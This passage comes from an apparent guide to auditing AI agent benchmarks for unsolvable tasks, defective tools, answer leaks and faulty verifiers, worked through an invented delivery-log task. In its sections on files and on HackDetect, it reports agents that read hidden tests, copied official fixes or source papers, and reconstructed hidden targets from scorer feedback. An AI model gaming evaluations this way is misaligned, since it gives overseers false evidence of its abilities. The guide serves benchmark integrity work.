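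The builder can reduce this risk by requiring the reference solution to derive every value from the agent's own files, in this case by reading the header. A stronger check is to have someone who hasn't seen the solution attempt the task with only the agent's material. If that isn't practical, the builder can at least trace each fact in the solution to a place where the agent could find it.

This check was essential for *DevIntent* (Haing, Vidra and Setty, 2026), which deliberately removed information from its tasks to measure how often model-written code passes the visible tests but violates the programmer's intent. For each of 49 small programming problems, it deleted some requirements from the full description to make a vaguer prompt, and turned those requirements into hidden tests. The remaining visible test had to be passable from the vague prompt alone.

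One prompt, for example, specifies only the unique elements in a list, while the full description also requires them to be in ascending order. The visible test uses the list −2, 4, 4, 6, 6, which is already in order, so code that only removes duplicates passes. If the list had been out of order, a programmer could have followed the prompt exactly and still failed.

Nine of the 49 problems failed this prompt-only check at first. Some had type errors or output-format problems, and in others the visible test included a hidden requirement. Two more problems had errors that the researchers found only by running the correct solution against all the tests, so the prompt-only check could not replace the reference run.

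All 49 reference solutions passed after the repairs, but HumanEval/112 still looks doubtful. Neither of the two models in the study passed its visible test in five attempts, although each passed more than 92% of visible tests overall. The problem may just be hard, but Zhu and colleagues treat consistent failure on an easy task as a sign that the task may be impossible.

### Requirements that no solution can meet

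For some tasks, running a reference solution can't show that the requirements are achievable. In *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), agents write programs together with mathematical proofs that the programs meet their specifications, and the proof checker Lean verifies the result. The benchmark has 43 tasks with 2,705 specifications, and running reference code on examples can't show that a specification holds for every possible input. If a specification were impossible to meet, an agent's failure to prove it would look like a lack of skill.

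Vero therefore also accepts proofs that the benchmark is wrong. An agent can prove that the reference code violates a specification, that no program could satisfy a specification, or that several specifications can each be satisfied alone but not together. During construction, this process revealed 38 faulty specifications in nine of the 43 tasks, and the researchers repaired all 38.

One fault concerned Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. One specification required the program to recognise "=" as padding, but another required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the standard character table, a range that includes "=". No program could do both, and manual review had missed the conflict.

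Such a proof leaves no doubt that the task is at fault, but agents may not find every fault. One auditing agent found 33 of the 38 and another found 30, with 25 in common. If the two searches had been independent, this overlap would suggest about 40 faults in total, but both agents probably found the same easy faults, so the real number may be higher. A specification can also be achievable but wrong. Checking whether the task can be solved would not reveal a problem with requiring the delivery-log program to print 19, because a program can easily do that.

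### Tools that do not do what they say

The checks so far can miss a faulty tool. Suppose read_file is supposed to return the whole file, according to its description, but its code skips the header. A reference solution that opens the file directly in Python still passes, while an agent that relies on read_file never sees the time zone in the header.

Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, looked for such mismatches in 34 state-changing tools from four benchmarks. They turned each tool's description into a contract that states when the tool should work, what it should change and what it should leave alone. For three of the benchmarks, a program recorded the environment's state before and after calling each tool and compared the result with the contract. The researchers checked the fourth by reading its code. They confirmed seven tool defects.

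One was in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The benchmark has a tool that adds mobile data to a phone line. The tool's description says the line must be active, but someone had disabled the code that checks this. On a suspended line, the tool added 40 GB, billed the customer $80 and reported success.

The clearest case was MedAgentBench, where agents work with simulated patient records. When an agent tries to change a record, it receives a message that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but the record stays the same. The MedAgentBench paper describes this deliberate simplification, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. The verifier then uses the success message as evidence that the agent made the change. Published success rates on these tasks, which range from 0% to 71% across 12 models, therefore measure only how often an agent sent the expected request.

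Bellibatlu and colleagues count a simplification in a tool as a defect only if it contradicts what the agent can read, so a builder can repair it by correcting either the description or the code.

Reference solutions would not have exposed the two τ²-bench defects, because none of them triggers either one. To test whether the phone-line defect could affect a verdict, the researchers constructed 1,120 attempts that suspend a line, add data and then reactivate the line. The verifier passed all of them with the defective tool and failed all of them with the repaired one. These attempts were designed to trigger the defect, so they don't show how often real agents encounter it.

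The researchers included some tools they already knew to be faulty, so seven defects in 34 tools is not a general defect rate either. They eventually covered all 25 state-changing tools in AgentDojo, and at least five did not match their descriptions.

The automated tests found fewer defects than reading the code did. Manual reading uncovered six of the seven tool defects, and a simple code scanner found the other. When the researchers planted defects, their checker missed most of them, usually because it never called the tool with values that would reveal the problem. A builder with limited time should therefore start by reading each tool's code next to its description.

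## Finding answers given away in the prompt

A prompt can reveal what the agent is supposed to notice and still pass every static and solvability check, so someone who knows the answer and the intended insight has to read it. A string search helps but misses some of the worst cases.

### How answers get into prompts

Many leaks start as notes that builders wrote for themselves. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) tested agents on extracting numbers from electronics datasheets. Their program copied each task's whole record into the prompt, including the correct value, its source passage and the allowed error. The task writers had also paraphrased the answers in a free-text description field, which leaked the number in most tasks. Nobody noticed either problem until a code review late in development.

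Worked examples in the prompt can also give away answers. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, report that the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, found a data leak in a τ-bench agent whose prompt included worked examples.

Sometimes the task's source material contains the solution. The prompts in SWE-bench Verified are real bug reports, and people who report bugs often suggest a fix. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) found that 37 of the 500 tasks had a direct solution in the report or in the discussion below it. An agent that sees only the report can't use a solution in the discussion, so fewer than 37 prompts may contain one. Mohl and colleagues also found reports that described the official fix word for word, including the files to change. They call this "arguably allowable",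 but say it makes the tasks essentially trivial.

When a model judge grades the work, the question can reveal the grading criteria. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, studied datasets that ask for a research plan or another long answer and grade it against a list of criteria. They had a language model judge whether each criterion could be inferred from the question alone. In five existing datasets, it judged that 11.9% to 34.1% of criteria could be, so a model could earn credit by paraphrasing the question. In their own dataset, they reduced this to 3.7% by drawing the question from a paper's goal and background and the reference answer from its methods and experiments. The same model wrote the new criteria and judged the leaks, so the exact figures need an independent check, but drawing the question and the answer from different material is a sensible precaution.

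Builders also add leaks on purpose, to be fair. For example, a reviewer tries the delivery-log task, overlooks the header, reports 19 and complains that the task is a trick. The builder then adds "mind the time zones" to the prompt, and the task no longer tests whether agents notice the time zones on their own.

### Auditing the delivery-log prompt

Here is an invented draft of the delivery-log prompt with several of these faults:

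> Count the complaints that customers made before their parcel arrived. Use inputs/deliveries.csv and inputs/complaints.csv, and print one whole number. Count each order once, even if the customer complained twice. Watch the UTC offset. For example, a complaint stamped 11:30 about a parcel stamped 15:00 does not count. Success criterion: the agent reports twelve early complaints.

Finding answers given away in the prompt requires a list of every text the model receives. The list should include the exact prompt that the builder assembled for the static checks, with the system prompt and any worked examples, and any messages the agent gets after making a mistake.

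**Extracting the answer from the verifier.** For this task the verifier rewards the number 12. The builder should list that number, the insight, and words that would suggest the insight, such as "time zone", "UTC", "offset", "New York", "five hours" and "clock". The audit script in *Self-Reflective APIs* builds its list in a similar way, combining known answers from the tables inside the validator (the program that checks the agent's requests) with paraphrases that the researchers wrote by hand.

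**The search should cover exact, normalised and paraphrased forms of the answer.** An exact search for "12" finds nothing in the draft. Normalising converts the prompt and the answer to a common form before comparing them. *Beyond Function Calling* ignores capitals, spaces, punctuation and units, and converts common number formats. If the conversion also covers number words, the search finds "twelve". The word list then catches "UTC offset".

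**The search misses hints that share no words with the list, so the prompt also needs to be read for them.** For instance, the search doesn't flag the example about 11:30 and 15:00, which gives away as much as "Watch the UTC offset" does. On the raw timestamps that complaint came before the delivery, so an agent that reads that it "does not count" will look for the reason and find the header. Only a reader who knows the insight is likely to spot such a hint.

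That reader can be a language model, if the builder asks it the right question. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) uses a model to check hints for mathematics problems, and tells it to flag a hint only if it states the final answer or an equivalent value, and to allow hints about methods and partial set-ups. This is reasonable for a study meant to supply methods without answers, but the same judge would pass "Watch the UTC offset". For the delivery-log task, the builder should give the model the insight and ask whether any sentence in the prompt would lead an agent to look for it.

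Another approach is to measure what a hint reveals. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests hints for multiple-choice questions about images by training a text-only program to guess the answer from the options, with and without the hint, but never with the image or the question. If the hint improved the guesses, it must have carried information about the answer. The paper also reports a manual check of 100 hints. None gave the answer away, though the true rate could still be up to about 3%. In the delivery-log task, the builder could show a model the instruction without the files and ask what might go wrong. If the model mentions time zones only when the 11:30 example is present, the example is a leak.

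**Rerunning the task without the suspect text** applies the paired test to a single sentence. Suppose an agent passes 17 of 20 runs with the 11:30 example and 9 of 20 without it. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 62, so the example was helping. A small difference would call for more runs.

A search for forbidden text only catches what the builder thought to forbid. Ye and Lin therefore repaired their prompts with an allowlist, a short list of the fields the agent may see. Any other field, including one added later, is left out by default. They also made both prompt-building programs use the same function and wrote 12 automatic tests to stop the leak from returning.

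Ye and Lin then ran everything again without the leak. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each passed all 25 tasks in three repeats, which is much better evidence that the models can extract the figures. But Ye and Lin had chosen the tasks, and the strings that a correct answer must contain, while the prompts were still leaking. They say they can't rule out that the leaky runs influenced those choices, so they had a second person work out the strings again without seeing the originals.

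### A leak that hid the result of an experiment

*Self-Reflective APIs* shows how badly a leak can distort a comparison. The study compares error messages to find which kind best helps an agent correct a rejected request. Its agents convert recipes, and the validator enforces rules that a model is unlikely to know, such as which brand of flour is acceptable for people with coeliac disease. After a rejection, the agent receives one of three responses: a generic error, a plain-English diagnosis, or the same diagnosis with a structured suggestion that contains the exact fix. The researchers expected the structured suggestion to help most.

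In an early version of the experiment, the plain-English diagnosis roughly tied with it. The researchers traced the tie to two leaks.

One leak was in the validator's messages. The plain-English diagnosis was supposed to describe only the problem, but it also named the approved brand, the replacement ingredient or the correct amount, so agents in both conditions got the fix, just in different wording. The researchers rewrote the messages so that one now says only that "a specific certified gluten-free flour brand is required".

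The researchers expected this to widen the gap between the two conditions more than it did. That led them to the other leak, the success criteria in the task text, which included notes like "Agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream". They had overlooked these notes because they had written them to remind themselves what success looked like. The agent saw the criteria in all three conditions, which raised its scores with the two weaker error messages and so made the structured suggestion look less useful.

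After both repairs, with 30 attempts per cell, the success rates were:

| Model | Generic error | Plain-English diagnosis | Diagnosis and structured fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7% | 46.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The structured fix now beats the plain-English diagnosis by 37 and 40 points on the two Claude models. The 13-point gap on GPT-4o mini could be due to chance.

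The researchers found the second leak because they kept looking after an unexpected result. This is a little worrying, since a leak that favoured their hypothesis might never have prompted a search. Running the audit before anyone sees the scores avoids this problem, and their published audit script suits this use because it can automatically stop an evaluation if it finds a leak.

The repairs also did not settle how much a diagnosis should reveal. One message says that a meringue should not contain a chemical leavener like baking powder, which makes the fix obvious, and agents solved that task in nine of nine attempts with or without the structured fix. Another message says that an approved flour brand is required but not which one, and agents solved that task in one of nine attempts without the structured fix and in all nine with it. The researchers acknowledge that less detailed diagnoses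 would have widened the overall gap in success rates and more detailed ones would have narrowed it.

After running the same audit, they repeated the study on an invented billing service. The structured fix succeeded in all 90 attempts, while the plain-English diagnosis succeeded in 47.8% of attempts. They consider this weaker evidence than the recipe results because they wrote the billing rules themselves and the structured suggestions are very close to an answer key.

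### Is the leak special to the benchmark?

A benchmark can have a high leak rate even if its builders were careful. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave models a bug report and asked which source files the fix would change. A report that names the right file gives away the answer. They searched 199 SWE-bench Verified reports for the path or name of a file that the official fix changed, and found at least one in 63 of them (31.7%).

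Yang and colleagues ran the same search on 199 control reports that came from the same projects but were not in SWE-bench, matched on features such as date and length. The search found a file named in 57 of them (28.6%). Both this rate and the SWE-bench rate are lower bounds, because the search finds only exact names. People who report bugs often name the file, whether or not the report ends up in a benchmark, so Yang and colleagues treat the leak as something to control for in their own experiment, not as evidence that SWE-bench is compromised.

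Whether a file name in the prompt counts as a leak also depends on what the task is used to show. The name gives away the answer in a test of finding the right file. But a programmer would normally get the name in a bug report, so removing it from a test of fixing bugs from ordinary reports would make the task less realistic.

To get a clean comparison, Yang and colleagues dropped every pair in which either report named a file, which removed 98 of the 199 pairs. The remaining benchmark reports averaged 172 words, compared with 328 for the dropped ones. The share of pairs removed ranged from 26.7% in one project to 76.0% in another. Deleting tasks that give away answers can therefore change what a benchmark covers, so it's often better to rewrite them.

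### What a search for the answer leaves behind

*Beyond Function Calling* describes one of the more thorough published quality processes. Its benchmark gives agents unreliable tools, and each task has one correct final answer. The researchers generated 2,610 raw tasks and kept 1,250 after an initial screen. They then ran an automatic search for the answer, and human reviewers checked whether anyone could infer it without running the tools. Of the 1,250 tasks, 54 failed the leak check.

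The reviewers inspected each failure and revised, regenerated or removed the task. After this and the other checks, they kept 996 tasks without substantive changes, 72 after revision and 38 after regeneration, and removed 144. Five reviewers spent 800 hours on the work. Two of them independently reviewed 200 tasks and initially agreed on 91.5%, but that figure covers all their decisions, so it is only weak evidence of agreement about leaks. The exact-match verifier agreed with human judgment on 97 of 100 sampled tasks.

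Even this process mostly looks for the final answer, while the benchmark is meant to test whether an agent can work out what is wrong with its tools. In one of the paper's experiments, when an agent failed, the researchers told it what the problem was, without giving the answer, and let it try again. Accuracy rose by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points across five models, compared with 3.5 to 11.5 points for extra attempts without the explanation. A prompt that contained the same explanation could therefore spoil the test even if a search for the final answer found nothing.

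### Telling a specification from a giveaway

A builder who has just found several leaks may delete too much from the prompts, including details that an agent needs and can't be expected to guess. Mohl and colleagues found SWE-bench Verified tasks where a model fixed the bug sensibly but failed because the prompt never stated a requirement, such as the name of a directory. In CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research, one task was to give the colour of a line in a chart, and the verifier rejected "light blue" because the expected answer was "blue".

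A useful rule is to imagine an agent that already has the intended insight. If it could still fail without the sentence, the sentence is a specification and should stay. If the sentence helps only agents that lack the insight, it is a giveaway. Applied to the draft prompt, the rule gives these results:

| Sentence | Without it, an agent that knows about the clocks | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "print one whole number" | might write a paragraph that the verifier can't read | Keep |
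| "Count each order once" | might count repeat complaints separately | Keep |
| "Watch the UTC offset" | still gets 12 | Delete |
| The 11:30 example | still gets 12 | Delete |
| "the agent reports twelve early complaints" | still gets 12 | Delete |

Some sentences specify something needed for verification but also give away the answer. Suppose the task also asked for the time of each early complaint. The prompt would have to specify a time zone so that the verifier could check the times, but "give the times in UTC" would reveal the insight. The builder can avoid the conflict by asking for order numbers instead, since those are the same in every time zone. In a similar case, Ye and Lin reworded a task because the operating condition that identified the required figure happened to be the same number as the answer.

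The rule also assumes that the agent can find the insight somewhere else. If the complaint log has lost its header, "the complaint log uses New York time" becomes a necessary specification. Putting that sentence in the prompt would make the task solvable but defeat its purpose, so the builder should restore the header instead.

After cutting the hints, the builder can give the shortened prompt and the files to someone who knows the insight but has not seen the reference solution. If that person can defend an answer other than 12, the builder has cut too much.

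## Finding answers given away by tools, files and feedback

Even after the builder removes the hints from the delivery-log prompt, an agent may still learn about the clocks from the convert_timezone tool. Agents can also read files, search the web and sometimes see scores while they work, and any of these can give away an insight or answer they were meant to find themselves.

### How a tool list reveals the insight

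An agent sees a tool as a name, a description and a list of arguments. Suppose the delivery-log task offers read_file, run_python and this tool:

```yaml
name: convert_timezone
description: "Converts a time to UTC. Use before comparing different logs."
arguments:
  time: text
  source_zone: ["UTC", "America/New_York"]
```

The tool's name refers to time zones, and its description states the hidden rule. The allowed values for source_zone identify the two clocks. Because the list has only three tools, an agent can guess that someone added this one for the task.

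Tools built for a single task can make it much easier. *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) turned a set of database questions into three benchmarks with different tools. One has seven general tools, such as filter_data and sort_data. Another splits these into many narrower tools, and the third has an endpoint written for each question, with names like get_free_meal_count_ratio. An agent built on GPT-4o completed 50% of tasks with the purpose-built endpoints, 15% with the seven general tools and 12% with the narrower ones. Not all of this gap is leakage, because the purpose-built version needs one call per question and the others need nearly three on average.

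### Auditing convert_timezone

The audit starts by listing everything the agent can see or call. For tools, the list includes the exact definitions sent to the model, with allowed values, as well as sample outputs and error messages. A tool with a harmless definition can still give away the answer if its output includes a line like "warning: times are in New York time".

The builder can then give a language model only the tool definitions, without the instruction or the files, and ask it to guess what difficulty the task's author had in mind. The builder repeats this 20 times with convert_timezone in the list and 20 times without it. If time zones come up in 19 of the answers with the tool and 2 of the answers without it, the tool is giving the insight away. This check takes little compute because it needs no agent runs, but a model prompted to look for clues may find more than an agent working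 on the task. The builder therefore also has to change the tools and rerun the task.

Renaming the tool is the simplest change, but the old name can still appear elsewhere. *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index Lowers Retrieval* (2026) gave every tool in one collection a meaningless name, and also had to mask 3,220 mentions of the old names in the documentation and six in users' requests.

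Renaming a tool also does little if its description and arguments still contain the clue. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) offered five models a choice of tools that could all do the job and differed in one respect. Tool names had a statistically clear effect in only 6 of 29 comparisons, compared with 21 of 30 for descriptions and 23 of 28 for arguments. On one task, when only the tools' names differed, four of the models picked the first tool in the list 79% to 96% of the time, so a renaming test should shuffle the list.

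A leak test should replace a tool's definition with one that is neutral but accurate, without hiding everything about the tool. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) replaced tool names, argument names and output labels with random codes and gave no descriptions, so agents had to learn what each tool did by trying it. Average completion across 15 models fell from 93% to 32%, although three models still completed everything. A fall like that mostly reflects the extra work of figuring out the tools.

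**Adding plausible distractors** makes the tool that gives away the answer less conspicuous. *ToolSandbox* (2024) adds 3, 10 or all of its remaining tools to a task, starting with those most similar to the necessary ones. For the delivery-log task, suitable additions would be a currency converter, a duplicate finder and a few other utilities that a data analyst might have.

Distractors can lower the pass rate for reasons unrelated to leaks. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ToolBottleneckBench*, found that showing agents 128 tools instead of 8 cut success by 12.3 percentage points across 21 set-ups. Most of the loss came from agents hitting a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply. In the six set-ups where this happened most, raising the limit sixteenfold shrank the loss from 43.7 points to 2.7. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem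 by keeping every list to ten tools or fewer.

A distractor can also mislead an agent. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, planted flawed look-alikes among the tools. Asked to convert five miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 skipped convert_units and called advanced_convert_units, which was described as having "research-grade" power. GPT-5.2's success rate fell by 11 points when such tools were in the list, while two Claude models showed no clear change. Distractors for a leak test should therefore work as described and have no hidden defects.

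The builder can separate these effects from a leak by running the paired test, with and without the time-zone sentence, on every tool list. An agent that already knows about the clocks has nothing to gain from a leak, so any fall in its pass rate must come from confusion, truncation or a missing capability. Here are some invented results, with 20 runs in each cell:

| Tools besides read_file and run_python | Passes without the time-zone sentence | Passes with it |
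|---|---|---|
| convert_timezone | 15 | 18 |
| The same tool, renamed tool_3 | 14 | 18 |
| convert_timezone and seven other data utilities | 8 | 17 |
| None | 3 | 18 |

Without convert_timezone, passes fall from 15 to 3, a difference of 60 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 30 to 77). Agents that already know the clocks differ do just as well without the tool, because they can add five hours in Python. The tool therefore helped only by revealing that the clocks differ. Renaming it barely reduced this leak, since its description still includes the instruction to convert times before comparing logs. Adding seven other utilities reduced the leak but probably did not remove it.

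An unchanged pass rate doesn't always mean that the tool list is clean. In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models mathematics problems with only the tools needed to solve them, with five distractors added, or with only the distractors. The three strongest models scored between 97.8% and 99.2% in every condition. GPT-5 called a tool on 3.9% of problems when it had only the needed tools, so changing the list could hardly affect its score. The builder should check the trajectories to see whether agents used the tools.

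There is still little published evidence on tool leaks. The published experiments measure whether agents choose and use the right tool, not whether a tool's presence tells them what the problem is. In the closest test, Elder and colleagues replaced all tool and argument names with labels such as func_7. Agents' performance dropped by about 3% on the benchmark with purpose-built endpoints, where detailed descriptions remained, and fell to nearly zero on the other two benchmarks. But agents had completed at most 17% of tasks on those two before the renaming, and the test shows only that agents need some usable indication of what a tool does.

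### When a descriptive name should stay

Real tools usually have descriptive names. Li and colleagues found that 169 of 288 publicly listed tools for sending email were called send_email or a close variant. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), three annotators with software experience compared the original names of 199 tools with more descriptive ones and, on average, rated the descriptive names easier to understand. A benchmark full of tools with names like tool_3 would therefore test a kind of work that is very rare in practice.

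It helps to ask whether the tool would be there if this task didn't exist. A courier company might give its analysts a standard toolkit of sixty utilities that includes convert_timezone. An analyst who sees it and thinks of time zones is using a clue that the real job provides, so the name can stay. But if the benchmark offers convert_timezone only on tasks with mismatched clocks, its presence is a hint that no real analyst would get.

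Giving every task the same toolkit keeps the choice of tools from hinting at the answer. One question in *Live API-Bench* asks for a footballer's defensive work rate on a given date. To answer it, an agent has to notice that the date column contains extra text and keep only the first ten characters. The column's description doesn't mention this, so the agent has to look at the data. The tool that can trim the text, transform_data, is one of the seven general tools available on all 665 questions in that version of the benchmark, so its presence doesn't reveal that the dates need trimming. An endpoint written for this one question could trim the text in its own code, and the agent would never need to notice the problem.

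If agents had no Python, they would need convert_timezone to solve the delivery-log task. The builder could then keep the tool in a larger shared list, cut the advice from its description and let source_zone accept any time zone. Agents should not get tools that only the builder needs. In *E-Bench* (2026), the model that writes the tasks can inspect the whole database and run code, but the agents solving them get only the ordinary business tools.

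### Files, public solutions and scorer feedback

Files are harder to list than tools because an agent with a command line can read far more than the folder named in its instruction. Shao and colleagues, who proposed the idea of protocol validity, collected several cases. In a SWE-bench Pro task based on Ansible, the container held both the corrected code and the hidden tests. The agent read them and submitted the official fix. In another task, based on OpenLibrary, the agent retrieved the fix from the project's public history. Both runs passed, although the agent didn't have to work out the fix in either.

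A search of the builder's own task folder would miss such files. The inventory has to start from the agent's account, in a fresh copy of the environment, and cover every location the agent can read, any version history, and anything it can reach over the network. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), which tests agents on physics simulation code, puts only agent-facing files in the working folder and runs the agent as a user without access to the references and evaluators. The benchmark's software verifies this separation before each launch. After the run, a language model checks the logs for network access and other forbidden actions, and any violation counts as a failure.

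*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software agents with memory, keeps the hidden answers and reference solutions out of the agent's container and stops a run if the container is unavailable. The agent still has network access, so the paper claims only that the files are isolated. The team adopted this arrangement after an audit invalidated its first results, which came from runs without isolation.

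Scorer feedback can leak an answer a little at a time. If an agent could submit any number of answers to the delivery-log task and learn each time whether it was right, it could count up from zero and reach the correct answer, 12, on its thirteenth attempt. More detailed feedback leaks the answer faster. In one task from the EdgeBench benchmark, the scorer reported the error on each test case, and an agent used those errors to reconstruct the hidden targets over more than 400 submissions.

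### HackDetect

An inventory shows what an agent could have used. To find out whether a shortcut affected a score, Shao and colleagues built HackDetect, an audit that examines finished runs. It follows a chain of three stages, which they call Expose, Exploit and Mislead. In one of their examples, a task from the benchmark AutoLab, the agent must find a sorting network for 16 inputs that uses as few steps as possible. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps that puts any inputs in order.

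| Link | What the audit has to establish | Evidence in the sorting-network run |
|---|---|---|
| Expose | The set-up offered information or control that could replace the intended ability | The task's metadata identified a known optimum of 60 steps, and the network itself is public |
| Exploit | The agent used it to obtain or improve its score | The agent submitted the published network, and its trajectory contains no search |
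| Mislead | The score overstates the intended ability | The scorer gave full marks, 1.0 |

The agent may have looked the network up or remembered it from training. Either way, it could have earned full marks without being able to search for a good network.

HackDetect works from the task's specification, the trajectory, the submitted work and the score record. It first reconstructs what the task was meant to test and what should have stayed hidden. A filter then picks out possible evidence, such as a read of a private file, erring on the side of including too much. A language model judges one piece at a time and can open the saved files, but it can't run anything or change the score. It must cite the exact events, lines and score entries behind its verdict, and a program rejects any citation to something that doesn't exist.

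An exposed file that the agent never used does not invalidate a run. In AutoLab's hash_join task, the agent must write a fast program that matches rows from two tables. The expected match count and checksum were in a folder it could read. The agent wrote a genuine matching program and never read them, so its score still reflects its programming. Even reading such a file would not make the score misleading if the contents had no effect on the submission. The builder should still move the file, because the next agent may use it.

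A score can also be misleading when the agent has exploited nothing. In a WildClawBench task, the agent read a book chapter and stopped without writing the required summary, but the scorer gave the empty submission full marks. HackDetect can therefore flag a run even when the agent's behaviour shows no sign of a shortcut.

### How much the shortcuts inflated scores

To measure the effect of a shortcut, Shao and colleagues use the gap

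G = score with the shortcut − score without it

Both scores must come from the same task. The second can come from, for example, a rerun after a repair or an experiment that removes the exposed information. For the invented convert_timezone results, G is 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60. The sorting-network run has no comparison score, so auditors can tell that its score was misleading but not by how much.

The audit covered 2,385 trajectories from 15 agent benchmarks. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems, 494 of 960 runs passed. The audit flagged 331 of those passes (67.0%), mostly because agents had found the source paper and copied its solution, so about a third of all attempts passed undeservedly. On AutoLab it flagged 24 of 36 tasks (66.7%), but that figure counts exposures and includes hash_join, where the agent did the work honestly. The rate was 21.7% or lower on every other benchmark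 and zero on several. Five of the samples contained only runs that already looked suspicious, so their rates can't be generalized to the whole benchmark.

On 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science runs, HackDetect's judge caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions, giving a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.76. This suggests that the count of copied solutions is, if anything, too low.

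Shao and colleagues could calculate G in five cases:

| Case | What inflated the score | G |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench summary | The scorer accepted an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench scoring loophole | The scoring process could be bypassed | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench feedback | Scorer responses revealed hidden targets | 0.835 |
| Finding causes in data | The order of the variables revealed which caused which | 0.621 |
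| Frontier Science | Agents could find the source paper | 0.447 |

These gaps show how badly a shortcut can distort a single result, but they are weak evidence of the typical distortion. The researchers needed cases with a usable comparison, and large, obvious failures are probably easier to find. They set up the causal example themselves as a test and took both EdgeBench gaps from scores that EdgeBench's team had published.

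The Frontier Science gap also may not isolate the effect of copying. Runs that closely matched the source averaged 0.850 and the remaining runs averaged 0.403, a difference of exactly 0.447. If the gap comes from comparing those two groups, some of it may reflect other differences between them, such as how persistently the agents worked. Running the same agent on the same problems with the source paper blocked would show how much copying raised the scores.

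## Reading and testing the verifier's code

Closing the leaks keeps agents from taking shortcuts, but the score still depends on the verifier's code. That code can test for something the instruction doesn't require, or fail to test for something it does. A builder can find many of these faults by comparing the code with the instruction. Others show up only when the builder runs the verifier on attempts whose correct verdict is already known.

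### Matching checks to requirements

Suppose the delivery-log task now asks for order numbers as well, to make guessing harder:

> Count the complaints that customers made before their parcel arrived. Count and list each order once. Write the count and the order numbers to answer.json. Do not change the input files.

A first version of the verifier might look like this, where EARLY_ORDERS is a list of the 12 correct order numbers, smallest first:

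```python
def verify(answer, inputs):
    if answer["count"] != 12:
        return "FAIL"
    if answer["orders"] != EARLY_ORDERS:
        return "FAIL"
    return "PASS"
```

The builder looks for the sentence behind each check and the check behind each requirement:

| Requirement in the task | Check in the verifier |
|---|---|
| Count the early complaints | The count equals 12 |
| List each order once | The list matches EARLY_ORDERS |
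| Do not change the input files | None |
| None | The list runs from smallest to largest |

An agent could overwrite the complaint log and still pass, because no check covers the input files. An agent that lists the right orders by complaint time would fail, because Python treats two lists as different if their items come in a different order. The builder repairs both faults by comparing sets, which ignore order, and by adding a checksum:

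```python
def verify(answer, inputs):
    if answer["count"] != 12:
        return "FAIL"
    if set(answer["orders"]) != set(EARLY_ORDERS):
        return "FAIL"
    if checksum(inputs) != ORIGINAL_CHECKSUM:
        return "FAIL"
    return "PASS"
```

Tests often require behaviour that the task description does not state, and they often accept wrong solutions. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) had a second author audit programming tasks that someone else had written. In 28 of 138 tasks, the tests required unstated behaviour. In 59, the auditor could write a wrong solution that passed.

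The team then regraded 1,890 stored programs with the repaired tests, and 170 verdicts changed. Because 83 programs went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, the overall pass rate rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%. But the gap between the best and worst models doubled from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points, so a stable average pass rate is poor evidence that a verifier's faults are harmless.

### A held-out test suite that needed its own audit

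Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, checked a set of tests in both directions. Gozel studied what happens when a search repeatedly keeps the programs that an evaluator scores highest. The evaluator combined visible tests with a model judge. A suite of 13 checks, held out from the search, measured whether the programs were correct.

One task was to merge number intervals that overlap or touch. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 and 93 programs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 with the evaluator but failed the held-out suite. The winning program also merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The visible test for touching intervals did not expose this error because it used 1–2 and 2–3, which a correct program also merges.

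Gozel also tried commit-first judging, in which the judge solves the task before seeing any program and accepts only programs that match its solution. This cut the number of overrated programs from 90 and 93 to zero. On a second task, parsing durations, the judge's solution was wrong, and the number rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75.

All of these figures depend on the held-out suite. To test it, Gozel wrote 16 deliberately broken programs, and the suite caught 15 of them. The one it missed sorts the caller's list in place. The suite did check for this, but it used a list that was already sorted, so sorting it changed nothing.

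Gozel calls a held-out check reachable if some known wrong program fails it while passing every visible test. A check that isn't reachable adds nothing to the visible tests. All 13 checks were reachable except the one with the sorted list.

Gozel tried to trace each check to a sentence in the specification and found two that nothing justified. One required the interval function to leave its input unchanged, and the other required the duration parser to raise a type error for certain inputs. Gozel did not find them until the paid runs had finished, and then ran every stored program against each check separately. Neither check had changed the number of overrated programs, but the unchanged-input check had inflated the correctness scores because every program passed it. Without it, average correctness on the interval task fell from 0.68 to 0.52 in one run and from 0.67 to 0.51 in the other.

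### Building a labelled test set

To test the delivery-log verifier, the builder needs the reference solution, some valid alternatives, some near misses (attempts with one small but real error) and some fabricated successes, which look finished although the agent didn't do the work. Here is how the repaired verifier handles six of them:

| Attempt | Correct? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Yes | PASS |
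| The right orders, listed by complaint time | Yes | PASS |
| 19 orders and a count of 19, from the raw timestamps | No | FAIL |
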